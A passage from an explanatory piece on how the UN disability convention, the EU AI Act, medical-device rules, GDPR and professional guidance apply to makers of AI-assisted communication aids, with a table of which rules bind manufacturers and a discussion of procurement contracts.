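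The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports the user's side of the argument most directly. Article 21 protects freedom of expression through all forms of communication that a disabled person chooses, explicitly including AAC, and calls on states to accept AAC in official interactions. A police force's refusal to take any statement from someone because they used a communication aid would be hard to reconcile with this. The convention dates from 2006 and doesn't address whether a sentence written mostly by an LLM deserves the same acceptance.

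The convention binds the states that have ratified it, which include the UK and all EU members but not the United States, which has only signed it. The convention doesn't directly bind companies, so a user whose device blocks a swear word can't rely on Article 21 alone to make the manufacturer remove the filter.

### Which rules bind a manufacturer

| Document | Does it bind the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
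| EU AI Act | Yes, if it supplies the system in the EU or people use the output there |
| Commission guidelines on the Act | No, though regulators are likely to consult them |
| EU code of practice on marking | No, companies choose whether to sign |
| EU and UK medical-device rules | Yes, if it supplies the product there as a medical device |
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Yes, if it processes personal data covered by them |
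| UN disability convention | Not directly, because it binds states |
| Royal College's principles | No, they advise therapists and their employers |
| Principles from Konadl, Gama and Sephton | No |

Companies that break the AI Act's ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, and those that break the transparency rules up to €15 million or 3%. The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but for small companies it is the lower.

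Contracts can make advice binding. RCSLT suggests that services use its principles when planning what to buy. A public service could refuse to buy a communication aid unless the maker gives notice of model changes, keeps a basic voice working offline, puts the AI's off switch within easy reach and includes an optional confirmation step. Such contracts could deal with many of the problems on Moulam's list sooner than new legislation. People who buy their own apps would benefit only if the manufacturer made the same changes for everyone.
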